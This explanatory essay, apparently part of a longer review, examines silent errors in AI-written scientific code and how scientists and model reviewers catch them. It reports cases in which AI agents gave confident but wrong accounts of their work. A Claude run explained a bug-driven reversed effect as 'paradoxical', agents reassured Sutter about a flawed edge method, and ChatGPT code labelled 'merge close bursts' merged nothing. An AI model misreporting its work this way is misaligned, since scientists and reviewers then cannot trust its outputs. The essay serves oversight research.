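
*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) reports 27 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated the eyes over 12 years. The original data and analysis script were public, so Keane's team had reference values. Claude received the data and a description of the variables, but not the original paper or the script.

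The team gave Claude three tasks. In the first, it only proposed research questions. In the second, it wrote and carried out its own statistical plan. In the third, it carried out a plan the researchers had written. Claude did each task three times in each of three versions of its software. Chat is a conversation, Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom and may choose its own programming language.

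One analysis measured how long eyes took to reach a score of at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart. It should have included 5,978 eyes, but when Claude wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs included only 5,794. Every run lost the same 184 eyes because the code used a strict inequality where it needed an inclusive one, like writing `age > 65` instead of `age >= 65`.

The lost eyes were about 3% of the total, and leaving them out barely changed the results. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years whether or not a run had lost them.

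All six runs lost the same 184 eyes, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Including the three Cowork runs would have shown a discrepancy, because two of them kept all 5,978 eyes. But the third also lost the same 184, so a majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong number by seven to two.

When asked directly in separate sessions without the data, Claude gave the correct published figure of 5,978 eyes, possibly with the help of a web search. None of the runs that lost the eyes used that figure to correct its result.

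### A variable that the plan had excluded

The researchers' plan specified which eyes were eligible, and seven of the eight runs that finished under it included exactly 5,978 eyes. A different mistake, in the main calculation, then became more common. This calculation was a Cox model, a formula that relates each eye's characteristics to how soon it reaches the outcome. The plan said to leave the number of injections out of the model, explaining that an eye that takes longer to reach 70 letters has time for more injections, so their number is partly a result of the delay the model is meant to explain.

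According to Keane, every run that divided the follow-up into time intervals, as the plan required, also put the injection count into the formula. Claude had copied the structure the plan described but ignored its instruction to leave the count out.

The reference hazard ratio was 1.434, meaning that an eye with a starting score five letters higher was about 43% more likely to reach the target at any given moment. Four of the eight runs returned ratios between 1.430 and 1.436, and the other four returned ratios between 1.219 and 1.264. Here, comparing the runs would have shown the scientist that something was wrong, but a majority vote would have been tied four to four.

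One of the four runs with a low ratio contained a further mistake that looked like an improvement. Concordance measures how often a statistical model correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach the outcome first, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The reference value was 0.749, but this run produced 0.867. The AI model had switched from R to Python and split the follow-up too finely, into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. A scientist who kept the run with the best fit would have kept this one. The same run also reversed the direction of another effect, so that better initial vision appeared to lead to a shorter period of good vision. In its written summary, the AI model called this result paradoxical and offered an explanation, but the cause was an error in the code.

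Other differences between runs were harmless. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 instead of 1.434 because they calculated it per letter rather than per five letters. The results agree, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44.

The reference script had a weakness too. It did not account for pairs of eyes from the same patient, which are likely to respond alike. Claude's runs had the same omission, so comparing them with each other or with the published analysis could not have exposed it.

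Claude did much of the work well. All nine of its plans used suitable statistical methods. The numbers it reported matched the logs in nearly every run. Of its 17 longer write-ups, 8 had no faults and 7 had only a minor one. At first, Claude didn't test the assumptions behind the Cox model in any run, but when the team later asked for such tests, it ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

Better plans did not lead to better code, though. Of the scripts written from Claude's two best plans, one crashed and the other included the injection count even though it had been excluded. The script from the vaguest plan got the number of eyes right.

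This small study tested one model on one data set that people had already cleaned, with three repeats of each combination. Anthropic has since released newer models. The results therefore show that identical silent errors can occur in every repeat, but not how often this happens.

### Models as reviewers

A reviewer that reads the code can find a mistake that every run shares. In the KernelBench case, two models spotted the wrong index by reading source code that had passed every test.

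*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) measured how well models review published research code. It collected 92 real mismatches between a paper and its code, mostly in computer science. Some came from problem reports on GitHub and the rest from researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. In one case, the paper's method multiplies a signal by one number and adds another. The code runs normally, but it first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so it implements a different method.

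Each of 22 models received the papers and code and listed the mismatches it could find. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 (46.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier helped validate the collection by checking mismatches that somebody had already described, which was evidently much easier than finding them without a description.

The models were best at noticing when the code left out a step that the paper described. They had the most trouble with steps in the code that the paper didn't mention, because code always contains many details that a paper can properly omit. Many silent errors are extra steps of this kind. In the ESFlow experiment, for example, one script dropped grid cells with negative runoff, a step that nobody had requested.

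When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave the best models the code without the paper, the models found about half as many of the real mismatches between the two. Performance also declined as the paper and code got longer.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs and counted only cases where the code implements a meaningfully different method from the paper, so the 46.7% doesn't measure how often a model would spot a wrong axis. A wrong axis may be easier to find, because it can be visible in a single line, or harder, because a scientist's private script often has no paper to compare it with.

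Model reviewers have improved quickly. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. No model at the time found much more than a fifth of them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on papers that evaluate public policies. The first models trained to reason step by step found about 30% of the errors, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July 2026. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that models were better than people at finding errors of method in clinical research, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

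A current model would probably find more than 46.7% of the mismatches that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected. It is hard to guess how many more, because the tests differ. The 99% for Codex comes from papers with a single error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an older model to measure false alarms. Comparing a paper with its code also means reading much more material. Half of the code collections that Baumgärtner and Gurevych used were longer than 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), almost three times the length of a typical paper.

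### A list of 872 errors in astrophysics

A reviewer that finds nearly every error may also report errors that don't exist. In November 2026, a post by the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer spread on X. It described a search of the astrophysics literature with Claude Opus 5.5 that had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. The accompanying website listed 872 errors.

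*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, disputes both the scale of the search and the errors. Most of the 50,000 papers received a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of only 659 papers, or about 1.3 per paper.

Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, then examined a few entries about papers he knew. The first was about a 2015 paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. The alleged error was claiming that simulations agreed with observations when the agreement depended on mixing different calibrations. Torrey thought the paper's claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so not an error. He also objected to Claude's proposed correction, which was barely readable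 and relied heavily on a single calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that criticise the 2015 paper's claim, so he had no obvious motive to defend it.

The fourth entry depends less on judgement. It alleges that a method for simulating supernovae fails to conserve momentum exactly, although the method's paper says that it does. An astrophysicist can test this by running the method and adding up the momentum before and after each explosion. The claim "agrees with observations" has no such test, because experts have to decide how close the agreement must be.

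Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors are Claude's own mistakes and that the project has made people spend time correcting an AI. That is a fair criticism of publishing such a list before experts have checked it. But Torrey chose papers he knew, not a random sample, so we can't tell from his examples what share of the 872 entries is wrong.

### How many alarms are false

Larger checks in other fields suggest that most of the mistakes a model reviewer reports can be real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in AI research papers. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83.2% of them. Across 2,500 papers, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If the same share of those were real, nearly 10,000 of its reports were correct and roughly 2,000 were false.

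In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used a model to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The model reported a mistake in five of them, and all five reports were correct. One concerned a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a section that had long seemed doubtful. Mathematics suits this kind of review because a proof is either valid or not, and an expert can quickly confirm a specific objection.

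The share of flagged scripts that are false alarms also depends on how common real errors are. Suppose a lab has 1,000 scripts, 50 of which contain a silent error, and a reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the correct scripts. The reviewer would flag 45 scripts with errors and 95 correct ones, so about 68% of the flags would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
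| 50 scripts with an error | 45 | 5 |
| 950 correct scripts | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are real. If 500 of the scripts had errors, the same reviewer would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90% would be real. A test collection in which every paper contains an error can therefore make a reviewer's flags look more reliable than they would be in a careful lab. If a lab keeps the same reviewer as models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the flags will be false.

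The review can still be worthwhile. About 0.6% of the scripts that the reviewer did not flag are wrong (5 of 860), compared with 5% of all the lab's scripts before the review. But somebody has to read the 140 flagged scripts, and each wrong "correction" they accept can make a correct script faulty.

### When a second opinion adds information

How much a scientist can learn from two matching results depends on how likely they were to match by sharing a mistake. Suppose the first run is wrong with probability e. Let r be the chance that a second run returns the same result if the first was right, and s the chance that it returns the same result if the first was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a matching result is wrong is

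es / (es + (1 − e)r).

The table uses e = 20% and r = 80%.

| Chance of repeating a wrong result (s) | Chance that a matching result is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 100% | 24% |

If s equals r, agreement leaves the chance of an error at 20%. If s is larger than r, agreement should make the scientist slightly more suspicious.

s is close to zero for a random slip, such as a mistyped constant, because a second run is unlikely to make the same one. s is much higher when something pushes every run towards the same mistake, such as a library default, an ambiguous request or an error in a document that all the runs use. In the eye study, the six Chat and Code runs behaved as if s were close to 100%.

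A scientist can lower s by making the second attempt differ in more than its random choices, for instance by asking for another method or programming language. This worked in two of the three Cowork runs, although the freedom to choose a language also led to the inflated concordance. Comparing intermediate numbers also helps. In the eye study, the median times agreed almost perfectly, but the counts of eyes and rows exposed two of the errors.

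A reviewer model helps most when it has information that the first model lacked or didn't use, such as the paper that describes the method. A narrow question can also help. For example, Claude tested the assumptions of its Cox models only after the researchers asked it to, although it could have done so from the start.

A model's review is less informative if the author has already used a similar model to correct the work. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them. An AI search for counterexamples found a major error in 5.95% of 656 mathematics papers from before August 2026, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The later figure represents only two papers, but the drop is consistent with authors fixing the errors that models can find. Errors that these models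 tend to miss would get past both the author's check and the search, so the true error rate may have fallen by less.

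## Whether scientists notice the errors

The scientist who asked for the code may still catch an error that every run repeats and every model reviewer misses, because they know what the code should compute. How often this happens depends on how scientists check generated code, and most of the evidence on their checking is self-reported.

### What scientists say they check

O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 accounts from an online survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for, how they used the tool, and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

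The three researchers drafted categories of checks from a fifth of the accounts, then separately coded 50 more and refined the categories. Agreement between a typical pair was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher coded the rest. They counted a check only if the respondent mentioned it. "I tested it" counted as running the code, unless the respondent clearly meant automated tests, which are stored checks that a programmer can rerun after every change.

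Twenty-one accounts were too vague or incomplete to use. The table gives shares of the other 506, many of which mentioned more than one check.

| Reported check | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Relied on domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
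| Compared the output with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 14 | 2.8% |
| Ran automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Compared with another AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

The most common check is whether the code runs, and a silent logic error always passes it. O'Brien and colleagues think it matters more whether a check uses evidence from outside the scientist's exchange with the model. At most 99 accounts, or about a fifth, mentioned a reference, a known result, a hand calculation or another person.

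Running the code was the only reported check in 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, but in only 7 of 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing. One respondent said that the longer and more complicated code gets, "the more I resort to just running the code". A scientist who stops debugging when the error message disappears can turn a crash into a silent error, as the self-debugging loop did in the ESFlow experiment. The accounts don't show how often this happened.

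These figures probably understate how much scientists check. About 29% of the respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests (automated tests of small pieces of code), so some may not have mentioned them here. Others may have overstated how much they check. Most respondents used chatbots, whereas current agents can run code and write tests themselves.

### Confidence and productivity

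Respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the tool's output on a scale of 1 to 5, averaging a little above 4. This confidence had almost no correlation with the number of checks they reported (0.05), which suggests that it didn't come from checking. It correlated more strongly with confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (0.30).

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. Short written accounts may be too crude a measure to show a connection between confidence and checking, or trust in the tool may partly replace checking. The data don't show which is right. Either way, a scientist's confidence is a poor guide to which checks they did.

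Years of programming experience made no clear difference to the number or kinds of checks people reported. Experienced programmers may still perform the same checks better, because two people can both write that they "looked at the output" when only one knew what it should contain.

In the full survey, 868 scientists rated statements about how productive they felt with AI on a scale from 1 to 5. O'Brien and colleagues compared these ratings with a score for four practices that help catch mistakes: testing, code review, version control (keeping a record of every change) and continuous integration (running checks automatically after each change). Of the respondents, 191 were familiar with none of the four. People who used the practices more tended to feel less productive with AI, and so did people with more programming experience.

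The two factors interacted. The fitted formula was

P = 4.45 − 0.217D − 0.554L + 0.207DL,

where P is perceived productivity, D is the practice score and L is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the years of programming experience. An extra point on D therefore changes P by −0.217 + 0.207L. That is a drop of about 0.15 for someone with one year of experience and almost nothing for someone with ten.

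Beginners who don't test their code may feel more productive because they notice fewer of the AI's mistakes, or because testing takes time and makes the tool feel slower to those who do it. The survey did not measure whether anyone's code was correct, and the formula explains only 4% of the variation in perceived productivity, so the formula can't be used to identify careless users.

### What the chat logs revealed

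O'Brien had more direct evidence from the earlier interviews with 14 researchers, because ten of them supplied logs of their chats with AI tools and one demonstrated a tool on screen. The logs contained three cases where the AI changed the behaviour of research code and the researcher did not notice at the time.

In the first case, a doctoral student in psychology asked ChatGPT to program the signal processing steps from a published paper, which included smoothing the signal over a window of a set length and merging events that were close together. ChatGPT returned about 40 lines of code that ran, but the window was twice as long as it should have been, and a block labelled "merge close bursts" did not merge anything. The student accepted the code and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

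An invented example shows how a block can appear to do this job:

```python
bursts = [1.0, 1.2, 5.0]     # times in seconds

merged = []                  # merge close bursts
for t in bursts:
    if t not in merged:
        merged.append(t)

len(merged)                  # 3
```

The loop removes only exact duplicates. If bursts less than half a second apart count as one, the answer should be 2. Someone who reads the comment and sees a loop that builds a list called `merged` could easily think the code merges nearby bursts.

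The longer smoothing window is just as hard to notice, because the result still looks like an ordinary smoothed curve. A single spike of height 6 becomes a bump of height 2 when averaged with two zeros, and of height 1 when averaged with five. If the analysis counts only bumps higher than 1.5, doubling the window from three readings to six makes it miss the event.

The second case involved an online experiment whose original programmer had left. A researcher gave ChatGPT two versions of an attention check, which tests whether participants are following instructions, and asked which to use. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling. But one version told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts. The choice could affect who stayed in the study, so it was a scientific decision.

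In the third case, a biologist asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of code that controlled cameras. The new version left out the part that turned the cameras on. The biologist discovered this the next day because there was no footage from the night. The loss was serious, but it made the error easy to notice. A wrong smoothing window is harder to notice because no data go missing.

Four of the 14 researchers said they used the AI's explanations to judge its code. One accepted a function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Judging code this way is circular unless the researcher checks the explanation against an outside source, since the explanation may misdescribe the code or clearly describe a wrong method.

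The interviews can't give an error rate. For a rough idea of what people miss, O'Brien cites an experiment by Kabir and colleagues, in which programmers reviewed ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions. Users with moderate programming experience missed incorrect parts in 39% of the answers. The answers came from an older model, and the participants knew that their task was to review them.

### Why a glance at the output often fails

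Many researchers inspect a table's size, column names and first few values. O'Brien describes a study by Ragavan and colleagues of people using ordinary language to make calculations in a spreadsheet. One user accepted a table of summary statistics because it had the right shape, although its numbers were wrong.

Different calculations often produce tables of the same shape, as the averages over stations and days did. Here a botanist wants the standard deviation of plant heights at two sites, and the data are a sample from a larger population.

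```python
heights = pd.DataFrame({"site A": [2, 4], "site B": [5, 9]})

heights.std()                     # 1.41 and 2.83
heights.to_numpy().std(axis=0)    # 1.0 and 2.0
```

Both lines use the right axis and return one number per site. pandas divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, the usual choice for a sample, and NumPy divides it by n. If a model converts the table to a NumPy array somewhere in a long script, the standard deviations are multiplied by √((n − 1)/n). With two plants per site they are 29% too small, and with 20 they are 2.5% too small. A scientist is unlikely to notice a 2.5% difference in a column of unfamiliar numbers.

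Scientists who look at a result will notice an error only if it moves the result outside the range they would believe. GPT-5's map of the water budget would have passed a visual check, because leaving out the land fraction changed the values by only 1 to 2%. Scientists notice more errors when they expect a narrower range, but in exploratory work they often don't have such narrow expectations.

Plots are a partial exception. Some respondents to the 2025 survey described plots as validating themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that looking at the plot may be the right way to check a change of colour or line width. But a plot with tidy labels can still show the wrong average, and looking only at the formatting does not check the numbers.

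### Analysts who knew there might be a mistake

Informal checks work better when people know what to look for. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 employees of a software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an AI tool that writes and runs code. The researchers chose ten analyses, eight of which contained errors. In one, the AI was asked how many of the items bought in November had been returned. It added up the units returned when it should have counted the different products.

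Another task concerned films and shows in several languages and genres. The AI calculated each language's share of the titles in a genre. According to Gu and colleagues, it should have calculated each genre's share of the titles in a language. This is a wrong-axis error, caused by dividing by the wrong totals. However, the request asked for a percentage of "the total number of shows within each genre", which, read literally, supports the AI's version. The analysts also had a fuller description of the goal. Without it, even a careful analyst could have approved the wrong table.

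Most analysts first checked what the AI had done by reading its explanation or code, often using the data tables to follow the steps. Once they noticed a problem, they tended to switch to checking whether the data made sense, and then searched, sorted and filtered the tables to confirm the problem. Both kinds of check were useful, and people with little programming experience could use the tables to follow a calculation they couldn't easily read in code.

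This order of work makes silent errors easier to miss, because the analysts often looked closely at the data only after something had seemed wrong. They also had several advantages in the study. A practice task had shown them that the AI could be wrong, they had around 40 minutes for one to four tasks, and the researchers had prepared tables of the intermediate results. A scientist at work may have none of these. Gu and colleagues studied how people check the AI's work and did not set out to measure what share of errors they catch.

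Their findings can be reconciled with the case of the user who accepted a wrong table because its shape looked right. A quick look at the shape catches errors that change it, such as a lost column. To catch other errors, the analyst needs some idea of what the values should be.

Some scientists in the 2025 survey had such expectations. One checked whether a matrix was symmetric, as it should have been. Another made two small data files "for which the answer was easily determined" and ran the code on them. A third used a small data set with a known regression result. These scientists informally made the same checks against known quantities that supporters of the fourth view recommend, without storing them as tests.

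### A colleague's question about cosmic voids

Experts do not always use what they know. The cosmologist Paul Sutter describes such a failure in *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (Nautilus, 2026). More than a decade earlier, Sutter had built VIDE, a program that finds voids, the vast and nearly empty regions between galaxies. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote its core. The new version was ten times faster, could handle surveys a hundred times larger, and dealt with gaps and edges in the data in a more sophisticated way.

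A galaxy survey covers only part of the sky and records no galaxies beyond its boundary, so a program that doesn't account for the boundary can mistake missing data for a void.

In February 2026, Sutter presented the new version to collaborators. About ten minutes in, one of them asked how it treated the edges, and Sutter answered easily. When the collaborator asked again and pointed, Sutter saw that the method was wrong, along with every result that depended on it. The essay doesn't explain the fault in detail, but describes it as subtle and more serious than a typo or a factor of two.

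Sutter had worked on the update for weeks and had "never felt a flicker of doubt". The agents had written the code, made the plots and drafted the commentary on them. Whenever Sutter checked their reasoning, they answered without hesitation. The collaborator, who had not spent those weeks with the agents, compared the result with what a treatment of survey edges should do.

Sutter knew the subject at least as well as most reviewers would, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the missed error. Talks don't reliably catch such errors either. This one did because someone in the audience looked at the right part of the method, asked about it, and asked again after getting a confident answer.

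### What a check costs

Sutter estimates that "a couple hours" of disciplined checking would have caught the mistake. Sutter already knew where the fault was when making this estimate, so it may be too low, but even several days of checking would have been short compared with the time the agents saved.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the code has a silent error, d the chance that the check finds it, L the number of hours lost if nobody does, and c the number of hours the check takes. On average, the check saves time if

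p × d × L > c.

Suppose 5% of scripts are wrong and a two-hour check finds 80% of the errors. The check saves time on average if an unnoticed error would waste more than 50 hours. An error is likely to waste that much time in a program that a group will use for several papers, but not in a plot that somebody will look at once and delete.

A two-minute glance that finds 10% of the errors saves time on average if a missed error would waste more than about 7 hours, so glancing is reasonable too. But it leaves 4.5% of the scripts wrong, compared with 1% after the longer check. The formula also understates the benefit of checking if L includes only the scientist's own time. Much of the harm from Chang's retracted structures, for example, fell on other laboratories.

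AI can also lower c. In *What My Thirty-Year-Old Algorithm Taught an AI*, Jaffe describes testing Almanac, a program that analyses data from the sky. Jaffe had Claude write a second program, based on a method that Jaffe and two colleagues had developed about 30 years earlier. It answered the same statistical question with a very different technique, and the two programs agreed for large areas of sky. The second program served as a pseudo-oracle, since Claude took its method from the older paper and code, not from Almanac.

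King, Abowd and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development*, from a project that maps how well communities and landscapes can withstand wildfire. The team used AI to produce maps and summary tables at every stage and to flag unusual values, and they used one model to criticise another's code. Team members also reviewed each other's work and tested how the code handled missing values. King and colleagues report that AI made this checking faster, but they don't say how many errors it found.

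### What the PLOS rules ask

Twenty-two environmental researchers published that article in *PLOS Computational Biology* in August 2026. They ask scientists to check that data load correctly, test unusual cases and compare intermediate results with what they expected.

In October the journal published a stricter set of rules, Auslander's *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (2026). Auslander asks researchers to use generated code only if they could have worked out the algorithm themselves, to verify every line, to check units and normalisation, and to test the code on inputs with known outputs. Researchers may use AI to help write those tests, but they have to check the tests too. They should also choose their statistical tests before analysing the data and not leave the choice to a model. The article is one researcher's perspective, and the journal does not require authors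 to follow it.

Auslander allows scientists to use AI for syntax when they already know what analysis they want. This describes many of the researchers O'Brien interviewed, who knew their subject but not the programming language. Such a scientist may know exactly which mean to compute but not whether `axis=0` computes it, so a wrong axis can go unnoticed. Auslander also requires that the scientist can independently verify that the code carries out the decision. Testing the code on a small table with a known answer may be more useful for this than reading the line.

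Requiring users to understand the algorithm is sensible, but it would not have stopped Sutter, who wrote the original program. It might have excluded Padhi, who had little mathematical training but caught errors by comparing results with known numbers. The advice on testing therefore has better support than the limit on who may use the tools.

Reading every line of code also becomes harder as agents write more of it. King and colleagues expect that the ability to state a scientific goal precisely will matter more than fluency in programming, whereas Auslander worries that trainees who rely on AI will never learn to judge its code. *Ten simple rules for building a collaborative coding culture* (2026) asks lab members with programming experience to verify any generated code, although its authors disagreed about whether to use such tools. A lab with one overworked programmer can't easily follow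 that advice. Auslander would also like the final output to be reviewed by researchers outside the project, who haven't spent weeks working with the same AI.
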